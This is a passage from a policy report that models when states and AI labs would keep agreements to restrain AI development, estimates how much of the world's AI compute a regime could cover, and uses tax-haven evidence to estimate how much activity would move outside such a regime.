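*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers a simpler calculation for two states that have agreed to restrain AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If either defects, both race. Losing the race is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe. Defecting doesn't pay if

value of winning × chance of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe < 1

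Suppose winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo and the first state to defect has a 75 percent chance of winning. These multiply to 1.125, so a state no longer gains by defecting once the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below 1 / 1.125, or 88.9 percent. That corresponds to a risk of catastrophe above about 11 percent. The paper's appendix uses the same example to calculate the chance of winning a state would need. At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a state gains by defecting only if its chance of winning is above 74 percent.

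The appendix also gives a level of risk above which defection is never worthwhile, however good the odds of winning, but the printed formula is wrong. If U is the value of winning, the level should be 1 − 1/U, not 1/U. When U is 1.5, the correct level is 33 percent rather than 67, so the agreement is safer than the printed formula implies.

The break-even risk changes quickly with the other two numbers.

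| Value of winning | Break-even risk if the defector wins 50% of the time | 75% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none needed | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% | 63% |

If the other state detects a breach immediately, the race starts nearly level and the first column applies. The paper suggests that states would value winning at 2 to 10 times the status quo if they valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount they held, and at close to 1 if they mainly wanted to keep what they had. It uses 1.5 as a compromise. This choice matters because a state that values winning at 3, with the same 75 percent odds, needs to see a risk of 56 percent before it prefers the agreement.

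The paper acknowledges that most states would rather lose to a rival than die in a catastrophe. If losing is worth half as much as the status quo instead of nothing, the break-even risk in the first example rises from 11 to 20 percent. If a catastrophe is also as far below zero as the status quo is above it, the break-even risk drops back to about 11 percent.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* fixes the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent and examines how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a state to pause. Its formulas imply that, in a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, a state will keep a pause that its rival is also keeping only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times or so as bad as winning is good. To pause while its rival races, it must think a catastrophe would be about 8.9 times as bad. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller,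 the first figure falls to about 0.8. A state that would keep a mutual pause may well refuse to pause first, even with the same view of the danger.

The two papers also imply different answers about which state will be harder to keep in an agreement. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the leader keeps its advantage during a pause, so it has less reason to race than the state behind it. The hardware paper assumes an agreement that treats both sides equally, so the leader would have to give up its better chance of winning. It suggests the weaker state could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. Which state has the larger L therefore depends on whether the agreement preserves the existing lead or erases it.

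### Put a number on L

The formula for one developer has no units, so a value of 1 here means the expected stake of a lab level with its rivals. In Gan's model that stake is 2B. A lab with a year's lead wins the 3B prize 55 percent of the time and expects about 2.65B, so the lead adds roughly a third to the stake. The table shows the same calculation for shorter leads and the result of using each value in the formula, where W is the free-riding gain. These estimates are this report's own and rest on Gan's assumed inputs.

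| Lead (months) | Chance of winning (%) | Value of the lead (L) | Threshold (c*) if W = 0 | Threshold (c*) if W = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 39 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 44 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 55 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.54 |

Now take a round figure of L = 0.3, with W at 0.4 and no penalty on outsiders (P = 0). The threshold is

c* = (0.20 + 0.0876 + 0.3) / (0.80 − 0.4) = 0.5876 / 0.4 = 1.47

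This threshold is above 1, so no level of coverage is enough. Even if every other developer were in the regime, a member would net 0.51 and an outsider 0.70. Full coverage stops being enough once L exceeds 0.11, which corresponds to a lead of a little over four months. Without free riding, coverage of 0.73 would be enough even at L = 0.3.

The formula simplifies by holding L constant at every level of coverage. In reality, an outsider gains no lead from skipping rules that nobody else follows. But if L grew in proportion to coverage, the comparison at full coverage would still be 0.51 against 0.70, and the regime would still fail.

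More importantly, the table ignores the danger a defector creates for itself. Suppose all three labs are following the rule that delays them by 12 months, then one returns to full speed. Its better odds raise its expected stake by 33 percent, and arriving a year sooner adds 3 percent. But its own research makes a catastrophe more likely, which cuts its chance of surviving to collect anything by 22 percent. Multiplying 1.33, 1.03 and 0.78 gives a net gain of only about 6.5 percent. At L = 0.065 the threshold is 0.88, so a regime is possible again.

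A figure of 0.3 is therefore right for a lab that thinks its own speed adds only about a fifth as much danger as in Gan's calibration. It could also be right for a lab under a stricter rule. If the labs follow the 69-month rule, one that returns to full speed gains about 41 percent even after counting the danger. It gains about 71 percent if it raises its capability spending only to 5 percent of compute, because it still wins the prize 88 percent of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent, compared with 39 percent at full speed. So a lab under a strict rule may gain most by cheating moderately, and a defector gains more under rules that slow their members more.

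### Why beliefs matter more than compliance cost

The next table shows how the threshold for a lab that breaks the 12-month rule depends on how much danger the lab believes its own speed adds and how decisive it believes a head start is. W is again 0.4, and there is no penalty.

| Danger the lab thinks its speed adds | Threshold (c*) if a head start counts as much as in Gan's model | Threshold (c*) if it counts half as much |
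|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 1.21 |
| A fifth of Gan's figure | 1.47 | 1.06 |
| Gan's figure | 0.88 | 0.54 |

No regime could keep the lab from defecting at the top left, but coverage of 54 percent would be enough at the bottom right, with the same rules and the same cost of compliance. By comparison, halving that cost would lower each threshold by 0.25, and eliminating it would lower each by 0.50. For a lab with L at 0.3, even free compliance would only bring the threshold down to 0.97.

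Beliefs about the danger do vary this much. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, well below either of the two levels in the model. A regime has to keep in the least worried developer, because that developer sees the most profit in leaving and its exit can lead the others to leave in turn.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about states. In its model, two countries are likely to accelerate when they believe the advantage of being first exceeds the risk. If they believe the risk is larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

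Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that beliefs about danger may not restrain anybody once a race is under way. If a catastrophe would destroy both sides whoever caused it, and the rival will deploy its system anyway, waiting offers no protection. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so only the prize affects the decision. Tan concludes that even smaller disasters, which others hope will serve as warnings, won't slow the race.

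The argument is sound if the rival will deploy regardless, but a regime is meant to change that. If other developers have credibly stopped, a defector can no longer assume that the catastrophe would have happened without it, so the danger again counts against defecting. The argument also depends on whether developers' risks add up. In Gan's model, each lab's research contributes its own danger, so a lab that slows down always reduces the total, even if its rivals race. Tan's result fits a race in which the winner's system alone determines the outcome. A developer that sees the race that way will give little weight to evidence of danger until it has good evidence that its rivals have stopped.

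## Measure who holds the compute

Coverage is the members' compute divided by the world's total. No government publishes either number, so the best figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips. The estimate of coverage depends heavily on which chips count as a member's. The White House accord, for example, covers about 38 percent of the world's AI compute if you count only the chips its signatories use, and about 55 percent if you also count the chips they own and rent to others.

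### How much compute exists

Analysts estimate total AI compute from sales, using chip companies' revenue and prices to work out how many chips they sold. They convert the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed with an H100's at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips make up the large majority of global AI compute.

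In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of over 15 million H100-equivalents. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Not all of those were running at the end of the year, because chips take time to install. About 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would be 9 percent of those sold, and either 11 percent (three months) or 15 percent (six months) of those running.

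Many of these chips are not used for frontier models. By outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its chips in mid-2025 to choose ads and posts for its social networks. Such chips still belong in the denominator because their owners can reassign them, and Meta made frontier AI a much higher priority later that year.

The denominator also grows quickly. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier. If total sales stay on the 2.5-fold trend, companies will sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the stock will reach about 53 million by the end of the year. The latest ownership and usage figures are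 for the end of 2025, so they cover less than half of the chips that now exist.

### Four ways to count

The most complete data are on ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter, or the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

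OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. If compute is counted by owner, both could leave a safety regime while barely changing its measured coverage. If the five hyperscalers joined, measured coverage would be 71 percent even if their cloud customers ignored every rule. Counting by owner makes sense only for a regime that requires cloud companies to enforce the rules on their customers.

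If the obligations fall on developers, compute should be counted by user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading labs at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Lab | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the 16 million running (%) | Share of the five labs' total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11 | 28 |
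| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7 | 19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6 | 16 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4 | 10 |
| All five | 6.13 | – | 38 | 100 |

The last column is close to the 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent held by the imaginary developers A to E, so the sizes of those developers were fairly realistic, although their limits were invented. The column leaves out Chinese developers and smaller Western ones, so it overstates what the five labs could cover by themselves.

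The location of compute matters if governments enforce the rules within their own borders. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records show where most of them go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. Other countries together hold the remaining 18 percent or so, which is more than China holds. A treaty between the United States and China alone would cover about 82 percent.

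The American share is still rising. It was 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives older figures, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, which cover only the AI clusters that researchers knew about in 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

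A treaty might instead make each state responsible for its own companies, wherever they keep their chips. Companies headquartered in the United States own at least 74 percent of the world's AI compute, counting only the five hyperscalers and SpaceXAI, while Chinese companies own just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which could explain most of the gap between China's 5 percent share by ownership and its 10 percent share by location. It also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). If a Chinese developer rents an American company's chips in Malaysia, those chips count as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user.

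The choice of method therefore matters much more for China than for the United States, whose share stays between about 72 and 75 percent. China's share reaches 18 percent if one counts chips without adjusting for their computing power, as 何 notes, because China relies more on weaker chips.

Who holds the compute also determines how much of it the White House accord covers. Three signatories, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, own about 38 percent of the world's AI compute. Adding what OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies outside the accord brings the total to about 55 percent. That total is right only if Google applies the accord's rules to its cloud customers, so the lower figure is safer until it does. The accord does not cover all American compute, because Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it.

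### How good the estimates are

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips each customer buys, so Epoch AI estimates it from revenue figures. Nvidia has said that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. About 88 percent of that revenue came from data centers, and Microsoft presumably bought little else from Nvidia, so its share of data center revenue was a little over 21 percent.

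Epoch AI then compares these shares with each company's capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending. That seemed unlikely in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 percent. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers.

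The final figures are medians from a simulation that varies the uncertain inputs. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Google's and Amazon's purchases of Nvidia chips are harder to check against capital spending because both companies also spend heavily on their own chips.

Other gaps are larger. About a fifth of all AI compute belongs to smaller cloud companies and other owners, and nobody has published a full breakdown of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also warns that it assigns ownership informally, since outside investors may own part of a data center usually associated with one AI company. The H100-equivalent is based on peak speed and ignores differences in memory and in the connections between chips. According to Epoch AI, a broader measure of the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times.

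Usage estimates are better for some labs than others, and the estimate for OpenAI is the strongest. The company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million.

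The figure for Anthropic relies on weak evidence, a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

The five labs together would have used 27 percent of the world's running compute if all were at the bottom of their ranges and 55 percent if all were at the top, but neither is likely. They probably used less than half, but if installation takes six months instead of three, their share is 51 percent even at the median estimates.

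### What satellite images add

Sales figures don't show where a chip ends up, but large data centers are visible from space. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. They excluded one zone that had too little cooling for modern AI servers. Water vapor and moving fans showed which of the remaining buildings were running.

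Cottier and Bye then assumed that each building held the chips Huawei had been selling about four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Yet Horinger is probably one of the biggest AI sites in China, and a broad search found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

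One pair of sites can't establish national shares, but the comparison fits the customs data. It also suggests that inspection would take more work in China, where inspectors would have to visit 14 sites the size of Horinger to see as much compute as Colossus 2 holds. The 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, so images like these can reveal a large data center but can't confirm its chip count.

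### Coverage comes in large steps

The next table shows the smallest groups that would reach three levels of coverage, with the percentage each group covers in brackets. Microsoft's share is a rough estimate. If the company bought 21 percent of the 13 million H100-equivalents Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, it owned about 2.7 million, or 14 percent of the world's total.

| Way of counting | 50 percent | 70 percent | 90 percent |
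|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Google, Microsoft and Meta (about 50) | The same three, Amazon and Oracle (71) | All five, SpaceXAI, every Chinese company and about half of the remaining compute |
| User, as a share of all running compute | Out of reach for the five labs (38) | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| User, as a share of the five labs' compute | OpenAI and Google DeepMind (54) | The same two and Anthropic (74) | The same three and Meta (90) |
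| Location | United States (72) | United States (72) | United States, China and nearly half of the compute elsewhere |
| Owner's headquarters | United States (at least 74) | United States (at least 74) | Unknown, because a fifth of the compute has no identified owner |
| Chip designer | Nvidia (65) | Nvidia and Google (85) | Nvidia, Google and Amazon (about 90) |

Coverage rises in large steps because so few actors hold so much of the compute. If the five labs joined a regime one at a time, largest first, the covered share of their combined compute would go from 0.28 to 0.54, 0.74, 0.90 and 1.00. With a free-riding gain of 0.4 and no gain from a lead, the joining threshold c* was 0.72, which the three largest labs would be enough to clear. The same three would be needed for any threshold between 0.55 and 0.73, so the exact value of c* hardly matters within that range. At 0.75, the regime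 would also need Meta.

A single exit can also lower coverage a lot. If OpenAI left a regime that included all five labs, coverage would fall from 100 to 71.6 percent, just under the threshold of 72. The estimates are far too rough to determine whether the regime would survive OpenAI's exit. Some members are also impossible to replace. Without Google, coverage by owner can't exceed about 75 percent, and without the United States, coverage by location can't exceed 28 percent.

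When coverage is measured by who uses the compute, a rental contract can change it even if no one joins or leaves the regime. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent of what the five labs used at the end of 2025. If only Anthropic belonged to the regime, the deal would raise coverage by about five points. If only SpaceXAI belonged, it would lower coverage by the same amount.

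Growth could have a larger effect. In a projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. An agreement between those two companies would then cover more compute than all five hyperscalers own today. The projection is deliberately naive, and chipmakers would struggle to supply that much growth.

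### New chips are easier to cover than old ones

Among the counts that cover all the world's compute, only the count by chip designer reaches 90 percent with a handful of companies. Nvidia's 13 million H100-equivalents are about 65 percent of all the compute sold by the end of 2025. Google's TPUs add almost 4 million, and Amazon's Trainium2 chips about 0.9 million.

Production is even more concentrated further up the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes the processors for most AI chips and packages them with their memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. China is building its own supply chain, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

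A regime could use this concentration by attaching conditions to the sale of new chips. Nvidia, for instance, could sell only to buyers that accept the safety rules. Chips already sold are harder to cover, because the regime would have to find their owners and persuade each to join.

Rapid growth in sales makes new chips even more important. Suppose a regime covered every AI chip sold from January 2027 and none sold earlier. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold each year, coverage would reach about 61 percent by the end of 2027 and 85 percent by the end of 2028. If sales stayed at their 2026 level, coverage would reach only 38 percent and 56 percent on those dates. Both calculations assume that no old chips wear out. Coverage would be somewhat higher if some did.

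The conditions would also have to apply to each chip after its first sale. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers, and the final owner may rent the chips to someone else. If the conditions bind only the first buyer, the developer that trains a model on those chips remains outside the regime. Nvidia's signature on the White House accord adds nothing to coverage unless Nvidia passes the conditions on to its customers. Even if it did so for every new chip, about 53 million older H100-equivalents would stay outside the regime, more than two and a half times what the world had bought by the end of 2025.

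## Estimate how much activity will move out: evidence from tax havens

A regime that covers 75 percent of frontier compute on its first day may cover less a year later, because developers can move their work to places where the rules don't apply. Tax havens give some idea of how much work could move. When governments tighten tax rules in most places, some of the money moves to the rest.

### Where the money went

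In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened sanctions against any tax haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties to share bank information. Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Almost a third of that year's treaties were between two havens and did nothing to help the countries losing tax revenue.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, measured how the treaties affected deposits in havens. They used confidential quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements on the deposits that each country's residents held in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. The data showed, for example, how much French residents kept in Swiss banks before and after France and Switzerland agreed to share information. They compared such changes with those over the same period between countries and havens that had no treaty.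 As a check, they repeated the comparison for deposits between banks, which the treaties should not affect, and found no effect.

A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent. The effect on tax evaders was larger, because some of the deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to fear the treaty. If evaders owned half the money, which Johannesen and Zucman think is roughly right, they withdrew about 22 percent of their deposits.

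Very little of the money in tax havens went home. Total deposits there stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Each extra treaty that a country signed with a haven raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 percent in every haven with which it had no treaty, but not in the others. Deposits grew by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19.

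The treaties were also weak, which probably explains why most evaders didn't move their money. A tax authority could ask only about specific people it already had reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests in five years under more than 80 treaties, while a single Swiss bank admitted having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Low leakage can therefore mean that a rule is too weak to be worth escaping. If an AI regime imposes real delays and moving is as easy, more than 11 percent of activity will probably move out.

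### Why the last haven costs the most

Johannesen and Zucman favor one agreement with all the havens over a series of separate treaties. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) gives a theoretical reason. In its model, a high-tax country offers to pay two havens to close. The havens compete for savers and charge them a fee for hiding money.

Suppose the country would collect $100 million if all its savers paid their tax. Savers who together owe $60 million never move their money. A second group, which owes $10 million, will use only the first haven, and a third, which also owes $10 million, will use only the second. The remaining savers, who together owe $20 million, choose whichever haven is cheaper.

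While both havens are open, competition for this last group limits each haven's expected income to $10 million, which is what it could earn by ignoring the group and charging its loyal customers a fee equal to the tax they avoid. If the country offers each haven $10 million on condition that both accept, it spends $20 million and recovers $40 million in tax.

Now suppose it buys out only the first haven, again for $10 million. The second no longer has a competitor, so it can charge its loyal customers and the undecided savers the full amount of their tax. It earns $30 million and won't close for less. Buying out both havens in turn therefore costs $40 million, exactly the tax recovered.

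Closing only one of the two havens is even worse. With both open, savers pay them $20 million in fees. If the government buys out one for $10 million, savers pay $30 million in fees to the one still open, so the total leaving the country doubles to $40 million.

The order in which havens are closed also affects the total cost. If the havens' loyal customers owe $15 million and $5 million instead of $10 million each, closing the larger haven first costs $40 million in total, while closing the smaller one first costs about $46 million. Elsayyad and Konrad observe that the actual campaign concentrated on smaller havens.

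In the model, the country pays havens instead of punishing them, mainly for simplicity. Sanctions would face a similar problem, because a haven would give in only if the sanctions cost it more than its business was worth.

The last country willing to host unregulated AI training could likewise charge a high price, which would make it hard to recruit into the regime. But that price would also weaken developers' incentive to move. In the model, a saver with only one haven to choose from pays as much in fees as the tax would have cost, and so gains nothing by moving. Similarly, as hosts become scarce, they take more of the developer's profit from relocating, and the value of a defector's lead, L, falls by whatever the host can charge.

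### How other countries collect what a haven leaves

The global minimum tax deals with havens without having to buy them out. More than 130 countries agreed to it in 2021, and it first took effect in 2024. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million and sets a floor of 15 percent on their tax rate in each country. The calculation has three steps:

1. The group divides the tax it pays in a country by its profit there, which gives its effective tax rate.
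2. If the rate is below 15 percent, the difference is the top-up rate.
3. The group multiplies the top-up rate by its profit in that country, after subtracting an allowance for staff and physical assets. The result is the extra tax it owes.

Three rules set the order in which countries can collect the tax (Deloitte, 2026). The low-tax country can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country collects under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect under a backstop, the undertaxed profits rule.

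If a German group's subsidiary in a haven makes €100 million after the allowance and pays 5 percent tax on it, the top-up is €10 million.

| Who applies the rules | Who collects the €10 million | Total tax on the haven profit |
|---|---|---|
| The haven | The haven | €15 million |
| Germany, but not the haven | Germany | €15 million |
| Only other countries where the group operates | Those countries | €15 million |
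| Nobody | Nobody | €5 million |

The company pays the same in the first three cases, so it gains nothing from the haven's low rate. If the haven stays out, Germany collects €10 million that the haven could have kept. The last haven no longer grows more valuable either, because it can no longer lower a company's tax bill.

Other countries can do all this without the haven's consent at the time. According to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), countries in the negotiating group don't have to adopt the rules, but they must accept that others apply them. The tax depends on adoption by the countries where large companies have their headquarters or do much of their business, since companies can't easily abandon those countries. More than 60 countries and territories had implemented it by July 2026.

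*The Distribution of Profit Shifting* (Clifford, Miethe and Semelet, 2025) uses German administrative data to show that corporate groups pay less tax after they add a subsidiary in a haven. The €750 million line also exempts small companies while missing little profit shifting. In German data, groups above the line account for 95 percent of it, according to osna.fm's *US Exemption Risks Undermining Global Tax Deal*. A compute threshold relies on the same kind of concentration.

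### What has happened since 2024

The best evidence so far comes from an OECD working paper, *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, which compares multinational groups just above the €750 million revenue threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. The covered groups' effective tax rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). Thomas, reporting for Reuters, puts the extra tax revenue in the first year at €79 billion to €109 billion. The OECD found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment.

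That study shows that companies paid more tax, but not how much less profit they shifted. The only estimate of that comes from a model, which the OECD (2026) used to estimate that profit shifting is 22.6 to 44.6 percent lower than it would be without the tax. Even at the higher figure, more than half of the profit shifting would continue.

One reason is that a minimum rate removes only the gain from going below it. A company that pays 25 percent at home still saves 10 percentage points by reporting its profit in a country that charges 15. The OECD expects differences between countries' effective rates to shrink by just 19 to 25 percent. An AI regime with a low common standard would have the same weakness, since members with stricter rules could still lose developers to members that apply only the minimum.

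*Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) finds that low-tax countries now compete through incentives tied to real activity and through special regimes that fit the minimum tax rules. *The Effect of Global Anti-Tax Avoidance Efforts on Sub-National Profit Shifting* (2026) reports that companies more exposed to tighter international rules expanded in low-tax parts of their own countries.

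*Externalities in International Tax Enforcement* finds that high-tax countries have an incentive to pursue profits that companies report in other high-tax countries, which crowds out action against havens. AI regulators who compete to attract developers from one another could similarly neglect havens outside the regime.

### What the American exemption tests

The United States did not adopt the rules, even though Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation forecast that staying out would cost it more revenue than joining. If the rest of the world adopted them, the committee estimated, the United States would lose $122 billion between 2023 and 2033 by staying out and $57 billion by joining.

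But the United States had a third option, to make the others change the rules. It threatened them with taxes and tariffs, and in June 2025 the G7 finance ministers agreed to exempt American multinationals from two of the three collection rules, as TaxWatch's *A blank cheque?* recounts. The announcement followed Congress's removal of a proposed "revenge tax", according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026). In January 2026 the full negotiating group of 147 countries and jurisdictions adopted the exemption. This is a serious problem for any threshold that relies on penalties, because the payoff formula compares only joining with staying out, and a powerful outsider may be able to remove the penalty instead.

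An American group in the same position as the German one would still pay €15 million if the haven has a domestic top-up tax, because the exemption doesn't affect that tax. If the haven has none, no foreign country can collect the missing €10 million, and only American tax law can prevent the group from benefiting from the low rate. The exemption therefore weakens the pressure on havens as well as on American companies, because a haven that once gained nothing by refusing to collect the tax may now attract American profits that way.

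How much this exemption matters is disputed. The Tax Foundation argues that American multinationals already face effective rates above 15 percent and that the US system may be stricter than the global one. But a company whose average rate is above 15 percent can still pay only 5 percent on its profits in a particular haven. The Dutch government expects the exemption to cost it about €120 million a year, according to a report on MEXC.

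The OECD lowered its revenue forecast from $155 billion to $192 billion a year, in *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024), to between $91 billion and $155 billion. A senior OECD official attributed the reduction to a concession on tax incentives that is separate from the exemption, according to EY (2026). The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* blames the original forecast for assuming that nearly every country would take part. The data on companies' responses end in 2024, before the exemption began, so nobody has observed its effect on profit shifting. An OECD review due by 2029 will look for inversions, in which companies restructure to move their legal headquarters.

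The political effect came sooner. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, and Brazil has asked for a carve-out. ZEW, a German economic research institute, has urged the EU to suspend the tax because EU companies are at a disadvantage while no other large economy applies the rules. Developers C and D had the same reason to leave in the five-developer example.

A comparable exemption would do more damage to an AI regime. Countries can still collect the minimum tax on profits that American companies report there. But about 72 percent of recently acquired AI compute is in the United States, where no foreign regulator can inspect it.

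### Adjust the threshold for leakage

Let ℓ be the fraction of covered activity that moves out. A regime that covers c on paper then has an effective coverage of c(1 − ℓ). This has to reach the joining threshold, c*, so the coverage it needs on paper is

c* / (1 − ℓ)

The table applies this to four levels of effective coverage from the earlier calculations. The 11 percent column uses Johannesen and Zucman's estimate for all deposits, and the 22 percent column uses their estimate for tax evaders' deposits.

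| Effective coverage needed | With 5% leakage | With 11% | With 22% | With 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (no free riding, no lead) | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 (lowest at which a fine can deter cheating and still attract members, with W at 0.4) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.72 (free-riding gain W of 0.4) | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 | none |
| 0.88 (W of 0.4 and a lead worth 0.065) | 0.93 | 0.99 | none | none |

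Leakage raises the coverage threshold most when the threshold is already high. Leakage of 11 percent raises a threshold of 0.36 to 0.40 and a threshold of 0.88 to 0.99. If leakage ℓ exceeds 1 − c*, where c* is the threshold without leakage, even full coverage is not enough.

Leakage can change which developers a regime needs. Without it, the three largest labs provide 74 percent coverage, just enough for a threshold of 72 percent. With 11 percent leakage, their effective coverage falls to 66 percent and the regime also needs Meta. With 22 percent leakage, it needs all five labs.

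The formula treats ℓ as fixed, but it should fall as coverage rises, because fewer places remain outside. When a country's treaties drove money out of some havens, none of it moved to other havens that had signed a treaty with that country. The highest figures in the table are therefore probably too pessimistic. Stricter rules, however, tend to raise ℓ because they make moving more worthwhile.

A rule that follows developers abroad would also reduce ℓ. Suppose 22 percent of activity moves, but the developers' home countries can enforce the safety rules on three quarters of it. Then only 5.5 percent escapes the rules, and meeting a threshold of 0.72 requires coverage of 0.76 instead of 0.92.

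### Why compute moves differently

A company can shift profit by changing a contract between two subsidiaries, but to move a data center it needs a site, a large supply of power, thousands of chips and often years of construction. The OECD's finding that investment didn't fall is consistent with this, though a single year is too short to show whether companies will build elsewhere. For existing data centers, ℓ could be well below 11 percent at first, not counting smuggled chips.

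But a developer can move its work without moving its chips by renting compute abroad, much as a shipowner can register a ship in another country without moving it. In 2026, Chinese companies rented chips abroad with roughly as much computing power as all the chips they owned at the end of 2025.

The supply of rentable chips limits how much activity can move out. If outsiders hold 10 percent of frontier compute and can free a quarter of it, they can host work that uses 2.5 percent of the world's frontier compute, which is less than 3 percent of what members hold. The limit rises as outsiders add compute. A regime should therefore use a low ℓ for its first year and a higher one for later years, unless it can control where new chips go.

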